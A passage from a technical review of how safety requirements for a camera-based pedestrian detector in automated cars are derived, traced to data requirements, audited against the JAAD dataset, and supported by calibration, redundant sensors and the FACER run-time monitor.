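RQ1 and its refinements all address the car failing to stop when it should. Gauerhof and colleagues mention that the car also shouldn't stop unnecessarily, but leave that requirement out of their example. A detector that reports people everywhere on every crossing in every frame would therefore satisfy RQ1 and RQ1.1.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed in 2004, is a systematic way to look for such omissions. Older methods trace accidents to component failures. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) explains that STPA also finds causes that involve no failure. This makes it suitable for a neural network, which can run as built and still fail to detect a person. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba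 et al., 2024) reports that ISO 21448 proposes STPA for finding triggering conditions, and applies the method at the concept stage, before there is a vehicle to test.

The analysts first describe the system as control loops. At the crossing, the detector informs a controller, the controller operates the brakes, and the car's motion changes what the camera sees next. They then check each control action for four ways in which it could be hazardous, which *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists. Finally they look for the causes. For the control action "brake", the analysis might look like this:

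| Hazardous control | At the crossing | Possible cause in the detector | Covered by RQ1 to RQ1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not braking | The car drives into a pedestrian | It misses the person or places them off the crossing | Yes |
| Braking when this is hazardous | The car brakes hard for nobody, and another car hits it from behind | It reports a ghost | No |
| Braking too early or too late | The car stops on the crossing instead of before it | It first finds the person at 30 metres | Partly: RQ1 sets a distance but no time limit for the output |
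| Braking for too long or not long enough | The car releases the brakes while somebody is still crossing | It loses the person at close range | Partly: RQ1.1 limits misses, but RQ1 applies only at 50 metres |

Two of the gaps concern time, which an evaluation on separate still images doesn't measure. STPA doesn't determine how often any of these errors may occur, and its result depends on how well the analysts know the system.

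Researchers have adapted STPA to learned components. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) reports one approach that uses STPA to elicit requirements for learned perception and another that applies it to the whole system around a DNN. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the root cause in a conventional component, but that a network's failure may originate in its training data. The paper therefore proposes DeepSTPA, an extension that includes the development process in the analysis. One of its case studies is an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning.

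### From a crash probability to a single frame

Hazard analysis identifies the dangerous errors, but developers also need to know how many of them they can tolerate. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* found little work that systematically derives component requirements and links them to the system's requirements. Salay and colleagues call the pedestrian-crossing derivation compelling as an illustration but object that it offers no general method. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), uses probabilities to connect the component and system levels.

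The top claim in ISCaP is that the probability of a crash caused by misperception stays below a bound. Salay and colleagues split this bound among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving scenario $S$, such as approaching a stopped car, with the sequences of perception errors $M$ that would cause a crash in it. For each one,

$$P(\text{crash}, S, M) = P(\text{crash} \mid S, M)\; P(M \mid S)\; P(S)$$

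The middle factor is the misperception rate, the probability that a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that scenario. Improving the detector normally changes only this factor. The scenario's frequency $P(S)$ comes from the vehicle's hazard analysis, and simulation can supply the probability that the errors lead to a crash. Salay and colleagues then break down the misperception rate by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as glare or a crowded scene.

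A last step leads from sequences to single frames, since a detector is usually tested one frame at a time. For every combination of scenario and condition, testers collect $N$ frames and count only the errors that matter there:

$$m = \frac{\text{number of frames with the hazardous error}}{N}$$

Salay and colleagues call this a risk-aware metric. (Their printed formula counts the frames without the error, but their case study uses the share of frames with it.) The metric for a stopped car ahead ignores a parked car on a side street, whereas an ordinary miss rate gives both cars the same weight.

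For pedestrians, an obvious factor to include is their distance from the car. Gauerhof describes a metric by Lyssenko and colleagues that does this. It needs a distance label for every pedestrian, which they obtained by generating their images in the CARLA driving simulator.

### What the numbers for a stopped car reveal

Salay and colleagues analysed one pattern, a stopped car ahead, using a lidar detector called PointPillars and KITTI recordings from in and around Karlsruhe. Their car drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. A tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames.

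From physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. Since the tracker covers the first nine misses, the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames before a crash can follow. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If $p$ is the miss rate per frame and misses are independent, the misperception rate is at most

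$$\sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{55-k}$$

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on miss rate (99% confidence) | Bound on misperception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighting the two bounds by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a misperception rate of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of this rate, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. Their bound is high because the dataset has only 67 such frames. The easiest way to improve this safety argument would be to collect more test data rather than retrain the network.

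Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 metres apart and that the car meets a stopped vehicle at each one, so the bound allows one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic in some respects, since not every intersection has a stopped vehicle and not every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash. It still falls far short of showing that the detector is safe enough, and they don't claim that it does. They leave the acceptable level of risk to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

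The assumption of independent misses, by contrast, can make the calculated bound too low. Salay and colleagues concede that it doesn't hold for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If that happens with one stopped car in 1,000, the misperception rate is at least 0.001, ten times the calculated bound. The calculation therefore gives an upper bound only for cars that the detector normally recognises.

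A second weak point lies in the claim that the listed scenarios are complete. Salay and colleagues suggest, as possible evidence, a catalogue of American pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But people drove the cars in those crashes. An automated car may get into accidents that human drivers almost never have, such as those caused by braking for an object that isn't there.

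### Errors that persist

In 2025, Shahbeigi and colleagues derived requirements for a lane detector that take persistent errors into account. Their vehicle drives on a highway at 31 m/s and must have a probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour of leaving the safe drivable area. From this they derived that the perception system's error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then calculated a tolerable failure rate of 2.7% per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. In this calculation, the failure rate grows by 5% from each frame to the next to represent errors that reinforce themselves.

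The paper doesn't print the equation, but multiplying the 143 growing failure rates reproduces the figure:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p \cdot 1.05^{\,i} < 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.027$$

After about 75 frames, however, the factors exceed 1 and so cannot be probabilities. If they are capped at 1, the same target allows a failure rate of about 24% per frame. The result depends heavily on how one models persistence, and the authors give no measurements to support the 5%.

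They then require an accuracy of 0.889 instead of 0.973, arguing that other parts of the system and offline validation also reduce the risk. They don't quantify either reduction, so a reader can no longer trace the requirement back to the hazard. The other thresholds they give the machine-learning developers are a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

Their treatment of systematic failures is more convincing. If the network always fails on a particular input, the failure lasts as long as the input does, and no average failure rate can make that acceptable. They require developers to eliminate such failures and to go back through the safety process if they find any reproducible failure in validation. At the crossing, if the detector missed a pedestrian throughout an approach, developers would have to treat this as a defect to repair rather than add 45 misses to a total.

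### What happens when a part changes

Traceable requirements are useful when engineers change a component. Suppose they shorten the tracker's memory in the stopped-car example from nine frames to five so that it drops ghosts sooner. In ISCaP, the number of misses needed for a crash falls from 14 to 10. Repeating the calculation with the same detector raises the bound on the misperception rate from 0.01% to 0.64%, so the detector may no longer be good enough.

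Gauerhof's dissertation likens the misperception rate to the miss rate in RQ1.1. Both limit missed objects, but the same change to the tracker would not alter the "1 in 5 frames" in RQ1.1. The reason for that number is that the next component ignores single-frame changes. This is given in the text, where a careful reviewer could find it, but not in a formula. With STPA, the engineers would find the tracker in the control loop and know which hazards to re-examine, but they would need another method to get the new limit.

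Rueß and Burton describe a stricter alternative that derives a kind of perception contract by logic instead of probabilities. Engineers calculate backwards from the controller to find its weakest precondition, the full set of perception outputs from which it keeps the car safe. If the controller is replaced, the detector needs no new proof, provided that the new controller can cope with every output that the old one could. (The white paper states this condition in reverse.) The method would also handle correlated misses, because it doesn't rely on averages. But busy streets are as much of an obstacle here as for other perception contracts, and Rueß and Burton acknowledge that finding suitable simplifications still needs research.

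## From requirements to data, and what the detector's errors reveal

The detector requirements affect the network only indirectly, because training fits the weights to labelled images. What the detector recognises as a pedestrian therefore depends on who appears in those images and where people drew the boxes, which makes the training data a second, unwritten specification. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that a network gets its properties only implicitly, from its data and training, and that developers can't fully specify the content of the images. An ODD uses terms such as weather and road type, and each such description fits a practically infinite number of images, so the ODD can only guide where and when developers record.

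The data also sets priorities. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ is the loss. Every example has the same weight. If developers include ten times as many wheelchair users, errors on wheelchair users count about ten times as much in total. Abrecht and colleagues describe such oversampling as a way to account for the severity of an error. Keeping the proportions that came out of the recording is also a choice, and it gives wheelchair users almost no weight.

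### Fourteen requirements on the data

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 requirements for this second specification and grouped them under four properties. Relevant data resembles what the car will encounter, complete data covers the full range of what it will encounter, accurate data has correct labels, and balanced data doesn't neglect any class or feature. They then checked JAAD against each requirement.

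| Property | Requirement on the data | Result for JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | RQ4: images show a road from a vehicle's perspective | Met in substance |
| Relevant | RQ5: crossings are of types found on UK roads | Failed: no UK recordings |
| Relevant | RQ6: pedestrians are of types that may use UK crossings | Failed: no people with disabilities, no variety of skin colour, no umbrellas |
| Relevant | RQ7: image format matches the car's sensors | Met: compatible resolution |
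| Relevant | RQ8: camera position matches the car's | Met: below the mirror instead of above it |
| Complete | RQ9: sufficient range of environmental factors in the ODD | Failed: no fog, no variation in the sun's position |
| Complete | RQ10: sufficient range of pedestrians | Failed: nobody running |
| Complete | RQ11: sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Failed: most pedestrians far closer than 50 m |
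| Complete | RQ12: sufficient range of occlusion | No clear verdict: some partly hidden pedestrians |
| Complete | RQ13: sufficient examples of the effects of system failures | Failed: none |
| Accurate | RQ14: boxes contain the whole pedestrian | Not possible to judge |
| Accurate | RQ15: boxes at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest that fits | Not possible to judge |
| Accurate | RQ16: all pedestrians correctly labelled | Not possible to judge |
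| Balanced | RQ17: comparable number of samples for each relevant class and feature | Not possible to judge |

The box limits in RQ14 and RQ15 come from RQ1.2, which requires the detector to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. Testers measure this error against the labelled box. If the label cuts off an outstretched arm, the detector can be more than 50 cm out and still appear to pass, so RQ14 requires the box to contain the whole person. RQ15 prevents the oversized boxes that RQ14 alone would permit, which would mark free road as occupied.

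The 10% limit in RQ15 is strict enough for a person's sideways position but can be too loose for their distance. Through the car's camera, with its focal length of about 1,370 pixels, a person 60 cm wide covers 16 pixels at 50 metres. A box 10% too wide is then off by less than two pixels and shifts the person's centre by 3 cm at most, well within the 50 cm tolerance. A box 10% too tall matters more if a later component estimates distance from its height. The person would seem to be 45.5 metres away instead of 50, an error nine times the tolerance. RQ15 may be good enough for this car, because a stereo camera can measure distance without the box height, but not for a car with a single camera. The derivation doesn't state that it assumes a stereo camera.

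RQ16 comes from RQ1.1, the limit on missed frames. During training, a person without a label counts as background, and the loss rises whenever the network puts a box there. Missing labels can therefore teach a network to overlook people. Missing labels in the test data also hide these errors, because a test doesn't count a miss if the person has no label.

RQ13 derives from RQ3, which covers component failures. The data has to include the effects of the failures that engineers have identified, such as a scratched lens, so any failure they overlook will also be missing from the data.

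Only one of the 14 requirements, RQ15, contains a number. All five completeness requirements specify "sufficient" range or examples, so a reviewer can see that a dataset without fog fails RQ9 but can't tell how much fog would be enough.

### Auditing JAAD

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public dataset such as JAAD isn't sufficient for their scenario, which didn't surprise them. If RQ4 counts as met, JAAD meets three requirements and fails six, and five remain open. They reject RQ4 and RQ5 together, but the only reason they give is that JAAD lacks UK crossings such as pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic. The accuracy requirements remain open because JAAD's documentation names the labelling tool but doesn't describe how the labels were checked.

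JAAD's shortage of distant pedestrians is probably the most serious failure. RQ1 applies at 50 metres, where an adult is about 47 pixels tall in the car's camera. The detector does badly on pedestrians who appear only slightly larger, with an LAMR of 46.78% for fully visible pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, against 7.96% for those between 100 and 200 pixels.

Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. The authors accept RQ7 because the resolution is compatible, but they had justified the requirement with differences between lenses, such as distortion and darkened corners. JAAD's makers filmed with wide-angle consumer cameras, including a GoPro. The authors mention these cameras when they explain why they can't assess sensor wear. By their own reasoning, RQ7 should be open at best.

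Other verdicts may be too harsh. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* mentions a few clips at sunrise and sunset with the sun glaring into the camera, and people in hooded jackets or with umbrellas. Gauerhof and colleagues report none of these, perhaps because they overlooked them or used only part of the dataset. The dataset's weather labels support their verdict on fog, since the only options are clear, snow, rain and cloudy, but Gauerhof lists fog among JAAD's conditions in her dissertation. A safety case needs a count of clips for each condition, because without one even the same author can describe a dataset inconsistently.

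Such counts can also show a lack of variety that a list of locations would hide. JAAD has clips from five cities, but roughly 80% of the clips come from Kremenchuk, Ukraine.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic images

To fill several gaps, Gauerhof and colleagues suggest generating or altering images, for example to vary the weather or hide parts of pedestrians, but they prefer new recordings for UK crossings. Dangerous encounters are good candidates for synthesis because nobody can stage them safely and they rarely appear in driving logs. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) combines real conflict trajectories, maps and recorded human movement to render such encounters, and uses them to test seven driving models.

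Synthetic data can also have gaps. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) reports that only 9% of pedestrians in the CARLA simulator cross the road by default. Developers who want to train a detector for crossings would have to notice this setting and change it.

The benefit also depends on what the developers vary. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that detection in camera images became more robust when real images were mixed with synthetic pedestrians that differed mainly in facial texture. In the crossing scenario, however, a head 50 metres from the camera is only about six pixels high, so varying the faces is unlikely to help much with RQ1.

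Making synthetic data realistic is also difficult. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the generative networks often used to make synthetic images look real tend to add visual artefacts. If these artefacts appear only around inserted pedestrians, a detector can learn to find the artefacts instead of the people. For lidar, *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes earlier detectors trained only on synthetic data as far worse than those trained on real data, and aims to narrow the gap with a more varied simulation.

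An image that helps with RQ9 or RQ10 can thus violate RQ7, which requires the format that the car's own sensors produce. Unrealistic images are a worse problem in test data than in training data. A poor synthetic training image may only waste effort, and tests on real images can reveal any harm it does. If the test images are unrealistic, the tests don't show how the detector will perform on the road. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) propose adding simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data and call the result objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. That is true only if somebody has first shown that the detector responds to simulated shadows as it does to real ones.

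### Ten kinds of error

Checking data against requirements finds only the gaps that somebody thought to ask about. In *Considering Reliability of Deep Learning Function to Boost Data Suitability and Anomaly Detection* (2020), Gauerhof, Yuki Hagiwara, Christoph Schorn and Mario Trapp therefore started from the detector's errors and worked back to the data. They call data suitable if it doesn't under-represent anything relevant and doesn't lead the network to learn unintended correlations.

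They ran the detector on eight JAAD test videos in different weather. Some showed a plaza with a car park and a shopping mall, and the others a street with shops and sculptures. A frame counted as correct only if the detector found every pedestrian and reported none who weren't there. They then looked for what the errors in runs of wrong frames had in common. A scene changes little from one video frame to the next, so an error that persists probably has a cause in the scene, such as a person's clothing.

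They sorted the errors by hand into ten categories. The remedies in the table are theirs, except for the two new ODD entries, which follow from comparing the categories with RQ4 to RQ17.

| Error | Remedy | Related data requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misses a partly hidden pedestrian | More data | RQ12 |
| 2. Misses a fully visible pedestrian | More data | RQ10, RQ11 |
| 3. Misses a camouflaged pedestrian | More data, new ODD entry | None |
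| 4. Predicted box doesn't line up with the label | Better labels | RQ14, RQ15 |
| 5. Label missing | Better labels | RQ16 |
| 6. Ghost on a random object | More data | None |
| 7. Ghost on a signpost, lamppost, traffic light or barrier pole | More data | None |
| 8. Ghost on a tree or branch | More data | None |
| 9. Ghost on a statue | More data, new ODD entry | None |
| 10. Detects the same pedestrian twice | More data, better labels | RQ14, RQ15 |

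At the plaza, most errors occurred on a snowy day, and the authors traced most of these to two pedestrians who barely stood out from the background. One was at the entrance to the mall, and the other was close to the car, where a miss could be fatal. An engineer who compared only the error rates for each kind of weather would probably have ordered more recordings in snow.

The LAMR figures that Gauerhof and colleagues published the same year also suggest that snow wasn't the main problem. For fully visible pedestrians, LAMR was lower in snow than overall in three of the four size classes with results for both. But two people in one video are weak evidence, and snow can itself reduce contrast, for instance when it is behind someone in a pale coat.

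If camouflage is the cause, the ODD needs a new entry for how clearly pedestrians stand out from their background. It already covers light and weather, as well as pedestrians' age, size and pose. Developers could measure contrast by comparing the brightness inside a labelled box with the brightness just around it, and then require a minimum number of low-contrast pedestrians in the data. Without such an entry, people collecting more data have no reason to look for these pedestrians.

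The longest run of wrong frames came from the street on a cloudy day. The detector mistook a row of statues for people and missed several distant pedestrians on the pavement. The authors consider these misses less serious, since the car wouldn't normally drive towards the pavement and the detector did find the person crossing the road. This is reasonable as long as people cross only where the scenario expects them to. But a missed bystander counts the same in the frame total as a missed person in front of the car, so the total can't show whether the detector meets RQ1.1.

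The statues reveal a larger omission. RQ4 to RQ17 require a wide range of pedestrians but not of things that look like pedestrians. The detector requirements set no limit on false alarms, so nobody derived a data requirement from one. Four of the ten categories relate to this omission.

The two label categories help answer a question that the audit couldn't. In most cases of category 4, the detector's box fitted the person better than the label did. Together with the missing labels, this indicates that JAAD violates RQ16 and probably RQ14 or RQ15 as well. Some labels may be missing because of a labelling rule rather than by mistake, since JAAD's first labels left out bystanders. More images labelled under the same rule would have the same fault.

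### A box of noise

The eight videos contain only what JAAD's makers filmed. To see how the detector handles unfamiliar input, the same four authors pasted boxes of plain grey or white noise at random positions in the test images, not necessarily over a pedestrian. For pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, LAMR was 29.03% without boxes, 35.49% with grey boxes and 97.95% with noisy ones.

If the boxes did harm only by hiding people, both kinds should have done about the same damage. The authors suspect the noise spreads through the network's layers and disturbs detections elsewhere in the image.

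Ghosts could also explain part of the result. LAMR is calculated only at thresholds that give at most one false positive per image. If each noisy box triggers several confident ghosts, only a very high threshold stays within that limit, and it also discards nearly all real pedestrians. LAMR would then approach 100% even if the detector still found most people at its usual threshold. Missed pedestrians would make the car fail to brake for people, whereas ghosts would make it brake when no one is there. The miss rate at a fixed threshold would help to tell these cases apart, but the paper doesn't report it.

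Either way, the detector isn't robust, and none of the data requirements had pointed to this weakness. RQ9 concerns weather and light, RQ12 partly hidden pedestrians, and RQ13 known failures. None of these covers the authors' examples, a poster or T-shirt with a noisy print. RQ2 covers them in principle, because it requires performance in every situation within the ODD, but it gives testers no reason to try a noisy poster. Analysing the vehicle wouldn't have revealed the weakness either.

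Abrecht and colleagues call this weakness brittleness. They cite a case in which pasting a guitar over a monkey made a network detect a person.

Strong white noise is rare on real streets, so the test reveals a weakness without showing how often it would matter. The developers can still use it to write the missing requirement, for example that a patterned patch away from any pedestrian must not raise the miss rate by more than a stated amount. They can then add such patches to the training data. The authors also recommend a run-time monitor, because new patterns will keep turning up. The LAMR values describe one small network from 2020 and do not show how well current detectors handle noise.

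### When is the data good enough?

The four authors conclude from their error analysis that the data is balanced and RQ17 is satisfied once the network behaves reliably under all relevant circumstances in the ODD. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop collecting data, since nobody knows in advance how many statues the training data needs.

The rule is circular in a safety argument, because balanced data is meant to be a reason to trust the network, but under the rule the network's reliability is the proof that the data is balanced. RQ17 therefore adds nothing to the test results. The network could appear reliable, and the data balanced, even if the dataset contained no firefighters.

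Counting samples for each class and feature avoids this circularity, but developers can't do it for every combination. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and JAAD's roughly 2,800 people would provide fewer than three per combination on average. The developers have to choose the combinations that matter, and the hazard analysis is a better basis for that choice than the detector's score.

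The authors also recommend repeating the error analysis and adjusting the training data until the detector is reliable enough. If developers use the same test videos each time, they gradually fit the data to those videos. Abrecht and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation on one test set leaks information into development and can make the results unreliable. The final evaluation needs recordings that were not used to guide the adjustments.

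Sorting by hand adds to the uncertainty. The paper defines camouflage by low contrast but sets no threshold, so another team might put the same person under "fully visible". It reports no second, independent sorting. The ten categories are useful suggestions about what to investigate, but they come from a single network and eight videos from one dataset, so they don't show how common each error is.

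More recent work makes data requirements easier to check. Abbaspour and colleagues take nine dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence, which has no counterpart in RQ4 to RQ17, requires developers to keep information from leaking between training and test data, for example through neighbouring frames of one video or recordings of the same streets. This could easily happen in JAAD, because so many of its clips come from one town. Abbaspour and colleagues also rated three larger driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and found that each only partly covers completeness and representativeness, so JAAD's gaps are not unusual.

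They write requirements with pass and fail criteria. One is to have at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. This requirement is much easier to verify than "sufficient range", but they don't derive the 10,000 from a hazard, and 10,000 nearly identical frames would pass.

Another of their requirements covers pedestrians only up to 70% occlusion. It excludes a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car, although a real driver would want to know about that child. A precise threshold can still be wrong, so the 70% limit needs the same kind of derivation as the 50 cm in RQ1.2.

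### Searching for weak groups

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) replaces most of the manual sorting with an automatic search. Experts first list attributes from the ODD, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigns most of these attributes to a cropped picture of each pedestrian. An algorithm then searches for groups, defined by one attribute or a pair, with unusually high error rates.

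CLIP makes mistakes, which blur the differences between groups. The authors correct for this by checking 60 pictures per attribute themselves. Let $e_C$ be the error rate among pedestrians to whom CLIP assigns an attribute and $e_{\neg C}$ the rate among the others. Let $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ be the shares of these two groups that CLIP labelled correctly. The estimated error rate for pedestrians who really have the attribute is

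$$e_S = \frac{e_C\,p_{\neg C} - e_{\neg C}\,(1-p_C)}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

On the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, 65% of CLIP's "dark clothing" labels and 85% of its "bright clothing" labels were right. Suppose a network misses 12% of the pedestrians labelled dark and 4% of those labelled bright. The formula gives a true miss rate of 17.6% for dark clothing, so the uncorrected 12% is about a third too low. The formula assumes that the network's errors don't depend on CLIP's. The authors found that this doesn't always hold, which is plausible, since a blurred figure is hard for both models.

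They applied the method to three published networks. For a pedestrian detector on BDD100k, a driving dataset with many night scenes, it found a group of pedestrians with an error rate of 22%, against an average of less than 6%. This group made up 14% of those examined. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak groups on both BDD100k and Cityscapes, where many scenes are greyish. These results from other networks and cities are consistent with the camouflaged pedestrians at the plaza, although the authors didn't measure contrast itself.

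The search can find only weaknesses along the attributes that the experts list. The study also left out small pedestrians, partly because CLIP can't label them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the results. That excludes many of the distant people on whom RQ1 depends. The search covered only misses and would not have found the statues, since a list of attributes for ghosts would have to describe nearly everything else on a street.

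An interactive tool can cover false positives as well. In trials of *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined groups of errors by a car detector and found that it often mistook motorcycles for cars. One expert noticed snow in some of the images and used a query to gather snowy scenes into a separate group, to test whether snow caused the errors. With enough snowy clips, developers could use similar queries on JAAD to separate the effect of snow from that of low contrast.

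## Design measures: training, redundancy and run-time monitoring

Developers can build some essential properties into the network through training, but for the rest they need measures around it, such as a second sensor or a run-time monitor. Better data can teach a network to tell statues from people, for example, but it can't increase the camera's resolution or prepare the network for situations that nobody thought to record. The table lists common measures and the requirements they serve. Most of the measures come from the 2018 safety case by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton.

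| Measure | What it does | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Adds altered copies of training images, for example darker or partly covered ones | RQ2 (all situations in the ODD); RQ3 (component failures) if the copies imitate a known failure, such as a scratched lens |
| Regularisation | Discourages the network from memorising its training images | RQ2 |
| Calibrated confidence | Makes each score match the share of boxes that are right | None of RQ1 to RQ3, but a separate requirement in the 2018 paper |
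| Input check | Examines the image before the detector uses it | RQ2, RQ3 |
| Second sensor | Finds pedestrians by other means, such as radar or lidar | The vehicle's requirement to stop, even if the detector violates RQ1 |
| Degraded driving mode | Makes the car drive more cautiously | RQ1, by shortening the stopping distance; the assumption behind RQ2 that the car has a safe mode outside its ODD |
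| Run-time monitor | Signals when the car shouldn't trust the detector | RQ3; the assumption behind RQ2 that the car notices when it leaves its ODD |

### Limits of training

Augmentation prepares a network for the alterations that developers choose, so they have to test it with different ones. Gauerhof and her co-authors tested with images into which they had pasted random boxes, a technique first used for augmentation. A detector trained on such images might pass that test and still fail to detect someone in a patterned coat.

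Dropout, a common form of regularisation, switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network has to spread what it learns over many neurons. This reduces overfitting, but the network can still learn to rely on a misleading cue such as the pavement, because doing so lowers the loss whichever neurons are off.

A confidence score is calibrated if

$$P(\text{box is right} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

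so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are right. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, even on input unlike anything in their training data. Temperature scaling is a simple correction after training. The network computes a raw value $z$ for each box and converts it into a score. Developers divide $z$ by a constant $T$, which they fit on separate validation images:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

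With $T=2$, a raw value of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The order of the boxes stays the same, so LAMR doesn't change and the detector finds no additional pedestrians. Calibration helps the car's planner, which uses the score to set how much distance to keep. But it doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, which is the most dangerous error, because there is then no box to score.

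### Measures around the network

As an example of an input check, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton suggest suspending classification when an image has very low contrast. A check on the whole image could easily miss a single camouflaged pedestrian in an otherwise clear scene. While classification is suspended, the car has no pedestrian detection from this camera, so it needs a fallback.

A second sensor can provide that. Its value depends on how often it fails together with the camera:

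$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \cdot P(\text{lidar misses} \mid \text{camera misses})$$

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only 0.25% of the time. If the lidar misses half of the people that the camera misses, that rate is 2.5%, ten times as high. Misses can coincide because some causes affect several sensors at once. The 2018 paper mentions cold fog, which can blur camera images and ice up the radar. A parked van can also hide a child from every sensor on the car.

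Developers also have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, it misses fewer people but reacts to false detections from both sensors. If it brakes only when both agree, it reacts to fewer false detections but misses more people. RQ1 to RQ3 set no limit on false detections, so by those requirements alone, braking on either report looks better. A requirement limiting unnecessary stops would force developers to weigh the two errors against each other.

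A degraded driving mode can make pedestrians easier to detect. If the car slows from 60 to 30 km/h, its stopping distance falls from 50 to 19 metres, assuming the same braking and a delay of 1.5 seconds. At 19 metres, an adult is about 120 pixels tall in the camera image instead of 47, and a child of 1.10 metres is 79 pixels tall instead of 30. For fully visible pedestrians, the detector's LAMR is 7.96% in the adult's new size class and 20.22% in the child's, compared with 46.78% for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall. Driving more slowly may therefore help more than retraining the network.

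The car still needs a way to determine when to slow down. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton propose a cautious mode for objects detected with low confidence, but this doesn't help when the detector misses a person completely. A run-time monitor therefore has to check for signs of failure other than low confidence.

### How FACER works

In 2020, Schorn and Gauerhof introduced the Feature Activation Consistency Checker (FACER), a run-time monitor that checks the main network's intermediate results for unusual patterns.

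1. Each filter in the main network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. FACER adds up the numbers in each map $A_k$ to get a single value, $f_k = \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)$.
2. It joins the values from all layers into one vector. For the pedestrian detector, this vector has 2,966 entries from 27 layers.
3. It normalises each entry using the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that entry over normal training images:

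$$\hat f_k = \frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + 10^{-8}}$$

4. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons classifies the vector as normal or anomalous.

Summing a feature map discards the position of a pattern. This is useful because a pedestrian who walks from left to right is not an anomaly. But it also means FACER can't indicate which part of an image is unusual, so an alarm casts doubt on every detection in that image.

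Developers train only the small network and leave the main one unchanged. They can also train several sets of weights for the same vector, for example one for image noise, one for unknown objects and one for hardware memory errors.

### FACER's results

Schorn and Gauerhof tested FACER on three networks that classify small images of objects or house numbers. They used eight kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three networks (guessing gives 0.5). For the last column, they trained FACER only on the seven kinds of corruption not used in the test.

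| Corruption | Trained on all eight kinds | Tested kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise | 1.00 | 0.999–1.00 |
| Pixelation | 1.00 | 0.946–0.974 |
| Blur | 0.996–1.00 | 0.835–0.910 |
| Altered contrast | 0.990–0.998 | 0.805–0.875 |
| Altered brightness | 0.997–0.999 | 0.640–0.730 |

FACER detects known corruptions almost perfectly, but its performance on unknown ones depends on whether they resemble corruptions it was trained on. The four kinds of noise all add fine detail to an image, so training on three of them helps FACER detect the fourth. No other corruption is as similar to a change in brightness. When Schorn and Gauerhof trained FACER only on blur, which removes fine detail, AUROC on some kinds of noise fell close to 0, which is worse than chance, because FACER rated noisy images as more normal than clean ones.

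In a further test, on images of unknown classes, FACER reached 0.965 on the hardest combination tested, while two leading methods reached 0.816 and 0.802. It was slightly behind on some other combinations.

Gauerhof, Hagiwara, Schorn and Trapp then applied FACER to the pedestrian detector. Brightness was again difficult when they left it out of training. They suggest that JAAD's images vary so much in brightness that a dark image after strong brightening can still be darker than a bright one after slight brightening. The difficulty matters for a car that drives into low sun or out of a tunnel.

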